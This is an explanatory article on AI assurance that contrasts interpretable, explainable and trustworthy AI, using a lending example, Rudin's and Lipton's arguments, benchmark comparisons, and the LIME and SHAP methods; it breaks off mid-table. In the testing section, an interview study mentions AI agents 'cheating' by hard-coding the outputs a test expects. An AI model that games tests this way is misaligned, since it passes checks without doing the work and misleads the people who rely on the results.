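# Trustworthy, explainable and interpretable AI in AI assurance

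## What AI assurance is and where the three labels come from

AI assurance is the process of gathering and communicating evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) system meets stated requirements. The developer's testers, outside auditors, or staff of an organisation about to buy the system may do this work. The evidence is for whoever has to decide whether to rely on the system, such as a hospital board or a bank regulator. Requirements can cover almost anything about the system, including its accuracy and how it treats different groups of people.

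"Interpretable", "explainable" and "trustworthy" are easily confused labels for three requirements. An interpretable system is one whose workings a person can follow. An explainable system comes with an account of what it did. A trustworthy system is one that people are right to rely on. Researchers have defined all three words more exactly, but their definitions often conflict.

In *Enabling Artificial Intelligence Adoption through Assurance*, Freeman, Rahman and Batarseh (2021) call assurance a "safety valve" and describe it as measuring what a system can do and identifying the risks of using it. These risks include biased data, statistical error and poor security. They also warn that the data, the algorithm and the setting can change over time, so the evidence can become out of date.

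### Models, opaque models and a lending example

A model is the part of an AI system that turns inputs into an output. In machine learning, the branch of AI behind most current systems, a training procedure fits the model's rule to examples, so nobody writes it by hand. The system also includes ordinary software and, usually, people who act on the output.

Suppose a lender scores each applicant on two yes-or-no facts. A is 1 if the applicant has a stable income and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the applicant has no recent default and 0 otherwise. The lender approves applicants who score 0.50 or more. It has two candidate models. Model g is the formula g = 0.10 + 0.35A + 0.45B, and model f produces the scores in the table.

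| Applicant has | Score from g | Decision under g | Score from f | Decision under f |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | Decline | 0.10 | Decline |
| Stable income only (A) | 0.45 | Decline | 0.30 | Decline |
| No recent default only (B) | 0.55 | Approve | 0.40 | Decline |
| Both | 0.90 | Approve | 0.90 | Approve |

In g, a stable income always adds 0.35. In f, it adds 0.20 for an applicant with a recent default and 0.50 for an applicant without one, so a formula for f needs an extra term for the combination: f = 0.10 + 0.20A + 0.30B + 0.30AB. The two models' decisions differ only for applicants with no recent default and no stable income, whom g approves and f declines.

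With two yes-or-no facts as input, f fits in a table of four rows, but it stands in for a neural network too large to tabulate. Thirty such facts already make more than a billion rows, and a network that reads bank statements has no usable table at all. We therefore assume that the lender can enter an applicant and read the score, but has no table to consult. Inspecting the inside of the real network would not help much. According to IEEE's *Explainable AI*, deep neural networks spread their decision logic over millions or billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and no parameter corresponds to a concept in a readable way.

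Such a model is opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how it gets from input to output. Many authors prefer the term "black box". Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, add that opacity depends on who is looking. A model can be opaque to AI developers, who cannot follow the computation, to experts in the subject, who cannot find a scientific idea behind it, or to ordinary users, who cannot make common sense of it. A credit analyst may understand g at a glance while the applicant does not know what a weight of 0.45 means. An assurer testing a claim about opacity therefore has to ask first who is supposed to understand the model.

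### Verification, validation and testing

Engineers divide the checking of a system into verification and validation. *A Life Cycle for Trustworthy and Safe Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Levene, Adel and colleagues, 2024), a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory (NPL), distinguishes them with two familiar questions. Verification addresses "Are we building the product right?" and validation addresses "Are we building the right product?"

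For g, verification means checking that the software applies the weights 0.35 and 0.45 and approves at 0.50. There are only four kinds of applicant, so a tester can try them all. Validation means checking whether the people g approves repay the money and whether g turns away people who would have repaid it. Even a perfectly verified g can fail validation. For example, 0.45 is the wrong weight if a default during a recession is a poor guide to later behaviour.

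The formal definitions vary more than the two questions suggest. Batarseh, Freeman and Huang (2021), in *A Survey on Artificial Intelligence Assurance*, take theirs from older software engineering. Under these definitions, verification checks the products of a development phase against the conditions set at its start, while validation checks the system against its specified requirements. Levene and colleagues include the customer's requirements in verification, and define validation by whether the model's predictions are accurate enough for deployment. A test of g against a written requirement could therefore count as validation under the first set of definitions and verification under the second. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026), a framework for the continuous assurance of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), stays closer to the two questions. Auditors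 verify a system's controls against policy and thresholds, then validate the overall claim against outside acceptance criteria and the organisation's risk appetite. Afroogh and colleagues use "verification" for experts comparing a model's predictions with established knowledge and real outcomes, which most engineers would probably call validation. Readers therefore need to know which definition an assurer used to understand what "validated" means on a certificate.

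Batarseh and colleagues use "testing" to cover both activities. Testing works differently for AI than for ordinary software. Levene and colleagues give the example of a program that sorts numbers into ascending order. Only one result is correct, so a single wrong result means there is a bug. A model that assigns cases to two classes by comparing a probability with a threshold, as the lender's models do with their scores, can misjudge some individuals without being invalid, because its accuracy is the proportion of cases it gets right. If f declines one person who would have repaid, that mistake alone is not evidence of a bug. Somebody has to decide in advance what proportion of such mistakes is tolerable, because testing can't determine it.

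Testers have adapted several techniques to this situation. In metamorphic testing, they change an input in a way that should not affect the output, such as rotating an image, an example from Levene and colleagues, or changing the surname on a loan application. In fuzz testing, they feed the model invalid or random data. Both techniques need only inputs and outputs, so testers can use them without seeing inside the model. It is harder to judge when they have tested enough. For ordinary software, engineers measure the percentage of the code that the tests have run. The proposed equivalent for neural networks counts the neurons, the network's small computing units, that the tests have activated, but Levene and colleagues see no conclusive evidence that this count is a good measure of thoroughness.

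Assurance practice varies a good deal between industries. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), an interview study, found formal frameworks in safety-critical fields, where one interviewee was working on ISO PAS 8800, a standardisation effort for AI in road vehicles. In enterprise services, assurance was mostly improvised. An interviewee in financial analytics treated AI "as a junior developer" and cross-checked one model's work with others. Another wanted "constant validation", which their company had not yet systematised. Across these firms, people had to do the validation, and the work was growing faster than their capacity to review it. One interviewee also wanted evaluations to catch AI agents "cheating", for instance by hard-coding the outputs that a test expects. Such an agent passes the test without solving the problem, and an assurer who checks only inputs and outputs can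 miss this. Assurers therefore have a practical reason to want some view of how a system arrives at its results.

### How the labels entered assurance research

People wanted computers they could understand long before these labels existed. *Current methods in explainable artificial intelligence and future prospects for integrative physiology* traces this wish to 1958, when the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed inherently transparent systems that would use a formal language. Research on expert systems, programs that reason from stored knowledge, followed in the 1970s and 1980s. The term "explainable artificial intelligence" apparently first appeared in a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues, and a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA began in 2016 turned explainable AI into a research field.

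According to Batarseh and colleagues, most validation and verification methods from the 1970s to the 1990s dealt with expert systems and military simulations. Methods for systems that learn from data became common only in the 2000s and 2010s. This timing probably matters because engineers could read an expert system's rules, but a trained neural network has no such rules to read, so assurers had to write down the demand for an explanation as a separate requirement.

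Batarseh and colleagues define AI assurance as a process, applied at every stage of development, that ensures outcomes which are "valid, verified, data-driven, trustworthy and explainable to a layman", as well as ethical, unbiased and fair. Under this definition, an assurer who reports that a lending model is inexplicable has failed, or has not finished, whereas the report would be enough if assurance only meant collecting and communicating evidence. The definition also lists "trustworthy" alongside "valid", "explainable" and "fair", which leaves unclear what it adds to the rest. The paper's conclusions include "What is a trustworthy outcome?" among the questions that still need the research community's attention.

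Their main work was a review. They searched publications from 1985 to 2021 and identified more than 200 with relevant methods, then scored each on ten criteria worth one point apiece:

- whether the method is specific to AI
- whether the paper describes it formally
- whether the authors report successful results
- whether a large dataset comes with it
- whether it can handle big, real-world systems
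- whether the authors declare that they reached an assured system
- whether it is free of obvious limitations
- whether it generalises to other AI systems
- whether the authors applied it to a real problem
- whether they compared it with other methods

Two of the ten points thus depend on the authors' own claim that they succeeded. None depends on whether an explanation matches what the model computes, or on whether people who relied on the system were right to do so. Batarseh and colleagues say that the criteria reflect what makes a useful reference paper, and a high score can show at most that a paper is a useful reference.

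The papers' categories are more revealing than their scores. The table assigns each paper to a subarea of AI, such as explainable AI (XAI), deep learning, computer vision or reinforcement learning. These categories overlap because deep learning is a way of building a model, while explainability is a property someone may want a model to have, so a paper on explaining deep networks fits under both. Of the sixteen papers that scored nine or ten, six were listed under XAI. Some XAI entries are only loosely related to explanation, including a paper on internal audits at Google and the European Commission's 2020 white paper on excellence and trust in AI, so the label seems to have served partly as a general category for work on accountability.

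Trustworthy AI did not get its own category. Early in the survey, Batarseh and colleagues write that XAI and trustworthy AI have dominated the field in recent years, but a few pages later they report finding only a few papers on trustworthy AI, none with substantial formal methods. These statements are hard to reconcile, unless trustworthy AI was by then a popular theme with few developed methods. The way they searched may also help explain the small number of papers, since they name fair, explainable and ethical AI among the topics they used to widen the search, but not trustworthy AI.

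Researchers from the same circle soon gave trustworthiness more prominence. *Enabling AI Adoption through Assurance* (Chandrasekaran, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial outline, lists six assurance goals in three pairs: explainable and trustworthy AI, safe and secure AI, and fair and ethical AI. *The Path to Consensus on Artificial Intelligence Assurance* (Freeman, Batarseh and colleagues, 2022) likewise treats trustworthiness and explainability as two of several dimensions, along with data quality, performance and security. Under this arrangement, a lender could in principle rate f well on explainability and poorly on trustworthiness. Others place everything else under trustworthiness. MITRE's *The AI Assurance Landscape* (2025), for example, groups 11 categories of assurance needs under that heading.

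Interpretability was the last of the three labels to appear. It is in neither the survey's definition nor the tutorial's six goals. The subtitle of *AI Assurance*, a 600-page edited book (Batarseh and Freeman, 2022), also omits it: "Towards Trustworthy, Explainable, Safe, and Ethical AI". The book's third chapter is an overview of "explainable and interpretable AI", but it labels its experiments XAI models. A reader who learned the vocabulary from this literature could reasonably think that "explainable" and "interpretable" mean the same thing.

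### The abbreviations

XAI usually stands for explainable AI, but the term is loosely defined. McDermid, Jia and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence explainability* that people use it as a collective name for techniques that make models more transparent and interpretable. Levene and colleagues expand XAI as "eXplainable and interpretable AI", and TAI, which elsewhere means trustworthy AI, as trustworthy and safe AI. A claim about "TAI" in their sense therefore includes a claim about safety, which the 2022 tutorial would count as a separate goal.

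IAI can stand for interpretable AI, which aims to let people follow a model's workings. In the proposal of Afroogh and colleagues, it stands for interactive AI, in which communities of experts certify how well a system performs without claiming to explain its internals. A lender who kept f opaque and had specialists check its predictions against repayment records might satisfy the requirements of interactive AI, but certainly not those of interpretable AI.

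EAI has the least settled meaning of the four. *Blockchain and explainable-AI integrated system for Polycystic Ovary Syndrome (PCOS) detection* names its system EAIBS-PCOS, where EAI seems to stand for explainable AI. The paper uses XAI for its explanation methods, so the two abbreviations appear to mean the same thing there. *Embodied AI* (2025), a policy paper, uses EAI for AI that acts in the physical world.

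Wu, Buyya and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset*, separate EAI from XAI. They place XAI inside IAI, IAI inside EAI, and EAI inside TAI. They never spell EAI out, but their abstract and keywords pair ethical AI with trustworthy AI, so they almost certainly mean "ethical AI". They give little support for the nesting, which they base on an analogy with deep learning as a part of machine learning and machine learning as a part of AI. Their experiments, on 10,000 car insurance records, show that analysts make many judgements before they run an explanation method, such as how to fill in missing values and which features to plot. This supports the point that explanations depend heavily on the people who produce them, but it does not establish that one field contains another. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for Internet of Things* (2022) reverses the order and treats interpretable machine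 learning as a part of XAI.

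## Interpretable AI as a demand on the model itself

Interpretable AI requires that a person be able to follow the model that makes the decision. A lender who accepts this requirement has to use a model like g. Keeping f and adding a separate explanation of its decisions would not be enough, however good the explanation.

Definitions differ on how much a person must understand. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, calls a model fully interpretable if a human can understand the full set of causes of a given output. The same chapter mentions another definition, which only requires that a well-informed person can consistently predict the model's outputs. The two can conflict, since a loan officer who has watched f for years may predict its decisions well without knowing anything about how it works. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine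 Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, doubts that an all-purpose definition is possible. She describes an interpretable model as usually restricted in form, so that it is useful to someone or consistent with what experts know. For example, a lender might require that a higher income never lowers the score.

### Lipton's three senses of transparency

Many early papers called a model interpretable without defining the term. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguished three senses in which a model can be transparent.

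Simulatability requires that a person can work through the whole model, doing every calculation from the inputs and parameters in a reasonable time. Model g meets this requirement easily. It starts at 0.10, adds 0.35 for a stable income and 0.45 for no recent default, and approves at 0.50 or more. Working through all four kinds of applicant shows that a stable income never changes the decision, which an accuracy figure alone would not reveal. Applicants with a recent default reach 0.45 at best, and applicants without one get at least 0.55. Either the lender is asking about income for no reason or the threshold is in the wrong place.

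A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In g, for example, the weight 0.35 is what a stable income adds to the score. Lipton warns that such explanations are fragile, because a weight depends on which other inputs the model has. Vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the inputs also show who is old, very young or has a weak immune system. Similarly, if the lender added savings to g, the weight for a stable income might shrink, although nothing about the borrowers had changed.

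Algorithmic transparency concerns the method used to train the model. For linear models such as g, mathematicians can prove that training arrives at a single solution, even on new data, which gives some assurance to a bank that retrains its model every month. Lipton found no such guarantee for deep learning. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) instead uses the term to mean understanding the procedure by which a model generates its output. By that definition, a model that finds the most similar past applicant and copies that decision would be algorithmically transparent.

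Assurers can test simulatability and decomposability on people, though no standard method exists. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) used a survey with multiple-choice questions about a formula's output, and then about how the formula behaves when one variable changes. It used the share of correct answers as the measure.

### Scorecards, sparse trees and additive models

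A scorecard is a linear model with few inputs and whole-number points. Multiplying everything in g by 20 turns it into a scorecard that starts at 2 points, adds 7 for a stable income and 9 for no recent default, and requires 10 for approval. Rudin gives a real example with five terms, which estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release. People aged 18 to 24 at release gain a point, people aged 40 or over lose one, and the other points come from earlier arrests. A total of −1 means a risk of 11.9%, 1 means 50.0% and 4 means 95.3%. The RiskSLIM algorithm chose the inputs and the points. Doctors have long built such scorecards by hand, but finding accurate ones that way is slow, and one of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying.

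A decision tree asks a series of questions, and each possible series ends in a "leaf" that holds the decision. A sparse tree has few leaves. The decisions of g need only one question, whether the applicant has had a recent default. A rule list is a similar model written as "if, else if, else". Older algorithms add one condition at a time and, according to Rudin, might use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. The CORELS algorithm instead looks for the rule list that minimises

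share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

Here λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The search can be very hard in the worst case, but on the criminal records that Rudin discusses, CORELS found the optimal list in under a minute. A short list like this is transparent in all three of Lipton's senses.

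Generalized additive models (GAMs) allow more flexibility. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, give the general form, which in the notation used here is

score = s₁(x₁) + s₂(x₂) + … + sₖ(xₖ).

Each x is an input and each s is a function of that input alone. Model g is a simple case, with s₁(A) = 0.10 + 0.35A and s₂(B) = 0.45B. If the lender recorded income as an amount, s₁ could be a curve that rises steeply at low incomes and then flattens. A reader can plot the curves and study them one by one, because each depends on only one input.

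For the same reason, a purely additive model cannot reproduce f, in which the effect of a stable income depends on the applicant's default history. An extended version, the GA²M, adds terms for pairs of inputs, like the 0.30AB in f. So f would be quite readable if it really had only two inputs, but with thirty inputs there are 435 possible pairs, each with its own surface to inspect. Despite its name, the explainable boosting machine (EBM), a widely used model of this family, is interpretable in the sense used here.

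*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) sorts these families by Lipton's senses, listing decision trees under simulatability, and linear models and EBMs under decomposability. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but a particular model from one of these families may not be readable.

### Three cases that strain the concept

Suppose the lender uses a balanced decision tree with 10,000 leaves. Every applicant reaches a leaf within 14 questions, so a clerk could trace any single decision in a minute or two, but nobody could keep the whole tree in mind. Lipton noticed that a tree can grow much faster than the paths through it, and suggested that simulatability might have one subtype for the size of the model and another for the work needed to get an output. A rejected applicant may want to see only the path. An assurer who must confirm that no branch relies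 on, for example, the applicant's postcode has to check the entire tree, and would use a computer to search it. Billa and colleagues limited their trees to six levels of questions, or at most 64 leaves, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes.

A person cannot work through a linear model with thousands of inputs in a reasonable time. *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions* (2026) tests additive models on datasets with 4,296 and 5,000 inputs. The arithmetic of a linear model with 5,000 weights is easy, but at five seconds per weight, a person would need about seven hours to score one case. Each weight still has a meaning, but that meaning depends on the other 4,999 inputs. Only the learning algorithm is as transparent as it was for g. Using fewer inputs can make the model easier to understand but less accurate. In the same experiments,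 versions that apparently kept 500 inputs were the most accurate of the purely additive models on these two datasets, while versions that kept 50 did worse than other additive models. Lipton concludes that linear models are not strictly more interpretable than deep networks, and that a compact neural network can be more transparent than a linear model with very many inputs.

A model might score applicants with the formula 0.10 + 0.35z₁ + 0.45z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are unlabelled numbers from a data broker. The formula is simulatable because anyone can calculate the score, but it is not decomposable because nobody can tell the applicant what the score means. It is therefore a counterexample to the claim in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. An assurer who reads "interpretable" in a supplier's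 documents should ask which sense the supplier means, and whether anyone has checked that the inputs mean something to the people who will use the model.

### Rudin's argument

Rudin's paper is the best-known case for insisting on interpretable models. Its target is the post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model that a separate method produces after training. The argument runs roughly as follows:

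1. A post-hoc explanation cannot be completely faithful to an opaque model.
2. People who make high-stakes decisions need reasons that are faithful to what the model computes.
3. Interpretable models are often as accurate as opaque ones.
4. Therefore, people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

Rudin supports the claim about faithfulness with a short proof. A completely faithful explanation would be equal to the original model, so nobody would need the original. Afroogh and colleagues use the same reasoning to conclude that a model with such an explanation is an interpretable model. A rule that reproduced all of f's scores would be f itself. The rule "approve applicants who have both a stable income and no recent default" reproduces all four of f's decisions but not its scores, since it treats an applicant who scored 0.10 the same as one who scored 0.40.

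A model can also match another model's outputs without relying on the same factors. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. Because its model used race, ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, so a model that uses race can reproduce the scores of one that does not.

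I think this proof is strong against explanations that stand in for a whole model, and weaker against more modest ones.

An applicant with no recent default and no stable income could be told that a stable income would have led to approval. This statement is exactly true of f but omits nearly everything else about the model. Rudin objects that the smallest change that would reverse a decision can differ from person to person. Such statements are still true, though this variation makes them incomplete.

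The proof also fails for models that are opaque only because they are secret. Rudin counts these as black boxes too, and notes that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. A completely faithful account of COMPAS is therefore possible.

Rudin wants faithfulness in high-stakes decisions for mostly practical reasons. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and some may not know they need to. Complicated inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, so if clerks independently mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error, compared with 3% for a model with three entries.

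Lipton cautions that transparent models might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back improvements in health care if opaque models predict more accurately. He adds that human decision-makers are not transparent in any of his three senses. A patient could sensibly prefer an opaque model that misses fewer tumours, but would lose nothing by choosing an interpretable model that is just as accurate. Much of the argument therefore depends on the evidence about accuracy.

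### Does interpretability cost accuracy?

The best-known picture of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability comes from DARPA's explainable AI programme, which David Gunning and David Aha later described. The picture places learning techniques on a curve on which the more accurate ones are harder to explain. Rudin points out that the version in DARPA's 2016 call for proposals was based on no data and had no units on its axes. She also objects to comparing techniques on a fixed dataset, because analysts who understand a model can use it to find and fix problems in their data. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while correcting the data brought much larger gains.

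Rudin explains why accurate, simple models might be common using what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains all the models whose accuracy is within some tolerance of the best. A finite dataset rarely singles out one model, so this set is often large. If it is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr formalize this argument.

The lender's two models show how this can happen. Suppose that 4% of applicants have no recent default and no stable income, and that 55% of them would repay. Model g approves them all and is correct for 55% of them, while f declines them all and is correct for 45%. The models agree on everyone else, so their overall accuracy differs by only 0.4 percentage points. With a tolerance of one percentage point, both are in the set and the lender can choose g. Yet choosing between these almost equally accurate models reverses the decision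 for one applicant in 25.

The argument is weakest in its claim that a large set of models "probably" contains a simple one. A set can also be large because it contains millions of slightly different complicated models, so whether it contains a simple one has to be checked for each dataset.

Rudin's most famous example is a rule list that CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Rudin reports that its true and false positive and negative rates are similar to those of COMPAS. This is a good reason not to pay for COMPAS, but it is weak evidence about machine learning in general, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. A closer test came in 2018, when the credit-scoring company FICO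 ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed as well as black boxes on the data, and her team's additive model won a prize.

Single cases can be cherry-picked, so broader comparisons are more informative. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven generalized additive models with seven common models on twenty tabular datasets, in 68,500 runs. The common models included linear models and decision trees as well as opaque ones such as random forests and neural networks. They found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. Their evidence on interpretability is weaker, because they judged the models' visual output themselves, by properties such as smoothness and sparsity.

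Doohan and colleagues reviewed 143 papers that compared GAMs with neural networks on 430 datasets and found that neither was consistently better. Neural networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and those with more inputs, though their advantage narrowed over time. However, most of the networks were basic, and the strongest opaque alternatives to GAMs on tabular data have often been large collections of decision trees.

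*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 tabular datasets, includes those competitors. It rates models on the Elo scale used in chess. As *TabPFN-3* (2026) explains, a 400-point lead means a model should win about ten comparisons for each one it loses. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error was, averaged over the datasets.

| Model, after tuning | Type | Elo | Gap to the best method |
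|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Many trees combined | 1475 | 7.8% |
| TabM | Neural network | 1455 | 7.7% |
| LightGBM | Many trees combined | 1450 | 9.0% |
| EBM | Additive | 1236 | 15.0% |

These ratings imply that the EBM would beat CatBoost on about one dataset in five. There may still be no strict trade-off, but the EBM has a real disadvantage on average, and it has probably grown since. By November 2026, large networks pretrained for tabular data led the benchmark, and *TabAbax* (2026) reports that one of them, Kumo-Tabular, had a win rate of 94.6% against the other models. Elo ratings depend on which models are included, so the 2026 ratings cannot be compared with those in the table.

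Additive models have improved as well. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026) tested one that includes terms for pairs of variables on 300 datasets. It ranked 11th of 29 models at regression and 7th of 32 at classification. On 22 datasets where the test cases came from regions missing from the training data, its performance fell by less than LightGBM's on 18. Two datasets account for more than half of the total difference, so its typical advantage is smaller than the average. The result still matters to assurers, because systems in use often meet cases unlike their training data.

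Versions of this model without pair terms did less well in early trials. The model uses every possible pair of inputs, so thirty inputs produce hundreds of surfaces. The pair terms therefore add accuracy but make the model less simulatable, even though it belongs to a family generally called interpretable.

For tabular data, then, interpretable models often match the accuracy of opaque ones on a particular problem, but the best opaque models are more accurate on average. Rudin's two policy proposals still work in this situation because they require only a comparison on the task in question. The first would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. The second, milder proposal would make organisations that introduce opaque models report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. An assurer could ask the lender for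 such a comparison before accepting f.

### Images and language

The accuracy premise is weakest where a single input means little. If a camera moves slightly, every pixel shows something different, so a curve for each pixel would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision and that sparsity makes no sense for pixels.

Rudin's answer is to build a different kind of interpretability into the network. Chen, Li and colleagues added a layer that compares parts of a picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a bird, the network might find that its head and throat resemble those of a clay-colored sparrow, and then add up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that such networks are about as accurate as the networks they were built from. A person can follow the final sum and see which parts matched. But a deep network still computes the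 similarities, and the matching pictures do not show whether the network relied on colour, texture or lighting.

Language depends even more on combinations. An additive model that counts words gives "the bank sued the customer" and "the customer sued the bank" the same score. Terms for ordered pairs of words would help with this example, but a vocabulary of 50,000 words has 2.5 billion such pairs, and meaning often depends on whole paragraphs. People can still write readable models for narrow tasks, such as flagging messages that contain certain phrases. For open-ended writing and conversation, no model that a person can follow performs nearly as well as a large language model, which is one reason some researchers try to reverse-engineer the networks instead. Rudin's stricter rule would allow an opaque model here, because no interpretable model is equally accurate.

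## Explainable AI as a demand for an account

People can ask why a model produced a particular output even when nobody can follow the model. Explainable AI requires the system to come with an answer that suits whoever is asking. The lender could meet this requirement while keeping f opaque, for example by attaching reasons to every decision.

*GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), a framework for describing explanation methods, defines explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account meant to make an outcome understandable. One account is unlikely to serve everyone. A declined applicant may want to know what to change, a regulator may want to know how much default history matters across all applicants, and a developer may want to know why two similar applicants got different scores. Zhong also points out that the recipient may not understand an account as the sender meant it. An assurer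 therefore has to check both whether the account is true of the model and whether people understand it.

### DARPA's programme and NIST's four principles

DARPA drew up its explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Under the programme's definition, which Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, an explainable system should explain its rationale to a user, describe its strengths and weaknesses, and convey how it will behave in future. Letters that give reasons for each loan decision cover only the rationale, so a loan officer could read hundreds of them without learning that the model is unreliable for, say, self-employed applicants.

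The programme was for people who depend on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst who receives a recommendation to investigate something, or an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a route. Its goal was for them to "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. "Appropriately" implies that a good explanation of a bad system should make people trust it less.

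Gunning and Aha say that DARPA preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" partly because it was interested in the psychology of explanation. Even so, building interpretable models was one of its three strategies. The other two were to modify deep networks so that they learn more explainable features, and to experiment with an opaque model and infer a readable approximation of it. Eleven teams developed such systems, and another studied how people explain things to each other.

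DARPA judged explanations mainly by their effects on users. Its studies involved 12,700 participants, according to Turek's *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The teams measured users' satisfaction, understanding, task performance and trust. None of these directly measures whether an explanation matches what the model computes, although users who can predict a system's next output have probably learned something true about it. Shallow explanations may also have limited the results for users. Afroogh and colleagues cite Hoffman's review of 34 systems published between 2019 and 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations and very few let users explore the system and adapt it.

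The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made accuracy a separate requirement in 2021. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, set out these principles:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or its processes.
- Meaningful: the intended recipients can understand the explanations.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanations correctly reflect why the system produced the output, or how it works.
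- Knowledge limits: the system operates only in the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

The first principle sets no standard of quality, so a letter with the words "declined under our credit policy" would satisfy it. The next two can conflict. A printout of every parameter in f would be accurate but meaningless to an applicant. "You were declined because you have no stable income" is easy to understand, but it would mislead an applicant who has neither fact in their favour, because f would still decline them if they had a stable income.

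Explanation accuracy is also separate from decision accuracy. The lender could explain correctly how f reached a bad decision, or give false reasons for a good one. The fourth principle covers cases where the system should not give its usual answer. A bird classifier given a picture of an apple should report that it found no bird. Phillips and colleagues found little work on how to evaluate this.

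They add that some AI systems may not need explanations, and that humans are a low standard for comparison because their explanations of their own decisions are largely unreliable. Explanations can also reveal trade secrets. One explanation of f reveals little, but a competitor who collected the scores and reasons for all four kinds of applicant would have the whole model.

### Local and global explanations

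A local explanation covers one output or a small group of outputs, such as the decision on one applicant. A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. The applicant usually wants a local one, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs a global one.

The partial dependence plot, a common global method, shows how the average output changes as one input changes. Suppose half of the lender's applicants have no recent default. A stable income raises f's score by 0.50 for that half and by 0.20 for the others, so the plot shows an average rise of 0.35. The plot for g shows the same rise. A related method, individual conditional expectation, draws a separate line for each applicant. It would show two slopes for f and one for g, so an assurer could see that income and default history interact in f.

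Another approach is to train a simple model, called a surrogate, to imitate the opaque one. Mittelstadt argues that it is better to treat the surrogate as a tool for deriving statements about the original model than to call it the explanation, as people often do. These statements are only as good as the imitation. A local surrogate is accurate for one region of the inputs, and covering a larger region makes it more complicated or less accurate. A lender who explains one decision with a local surrogate should therefore not present the result as a general policy.

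### LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, builds a local surrogate. "Model-agnostic" means that it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. To explain why f gave 0.90 to an applicant with both a stable income and no recent default, LIME would work as follows:

1. Make altered copies of the applicant, for example one without the stable income.
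2. Enter each copy into f and record the score.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the applicant.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a linear one, to the scores, so that copies with larger weights count for more.
5. Report the numbers in the formula as the explanation.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, express the fitting step as a single objective. If h is the simple formula, x′ is a copy and w(x′) is its weight, the method looks for the h that minimises

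sum over all copies of w(x′) × [f(x′) − h(x′)]² + Ω(h).

The first part is the error of the imitation. The second, Ω(h), penalizes complexity, which in LIME is the number of inputs h uses.

Suppose the applicant has a weight of 1, each copy that differs in one fact has a weight of 1/2, and the copy that differs in both has a weight of 1/4. Without the penalty, the best formula is approximately h = −0.03 + 0.40A + 0.50B. It attributes more of the score to the clean default record than to the stable income. It gives an applicant with neither fact a score of −0.03, whereas f gives 0.10, but that applicant is the least similar to the one in question.

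The result depends on how quickly the weights shrink. With equal weights for all four kinds of applicant, the numbers for A and B are 0.35 and 0.45. As the weights of the altered copies approach zero, the numbers approach 0.50 and 0.60. Each pair is a correct answer to a slightly different question about the same decision, and f does not determine which question to ask. Slack and colleagues note that LIME defines closeness by a rule of thumb. An assurer who receives a LIME explanation should therefore ask what settings produced it.

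For images, LIME divides the picture into patches and makes copies with different combinations of patches blacked out. These copies may be unlike anything in the training data.

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payout among players who earned it together. SHAP, another popular method, treats the inputs as the players and the model's output as the payout. The calculation needs a baseline. For the applicant with both facts, the baseline here is the applicant with neither, who scores 0.10 under both models. SHAP then assigns A and B each a share of the 0.80 difference in score.

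The method adds the facts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the increases from each fact. Under f, adding A first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.30, and then adding B raises it to 0.90. Adding B first raises it from 0.10 to 0.40, and then adding A raises it to 0.90.

| Order | A under f | B under f | A under g | B under g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
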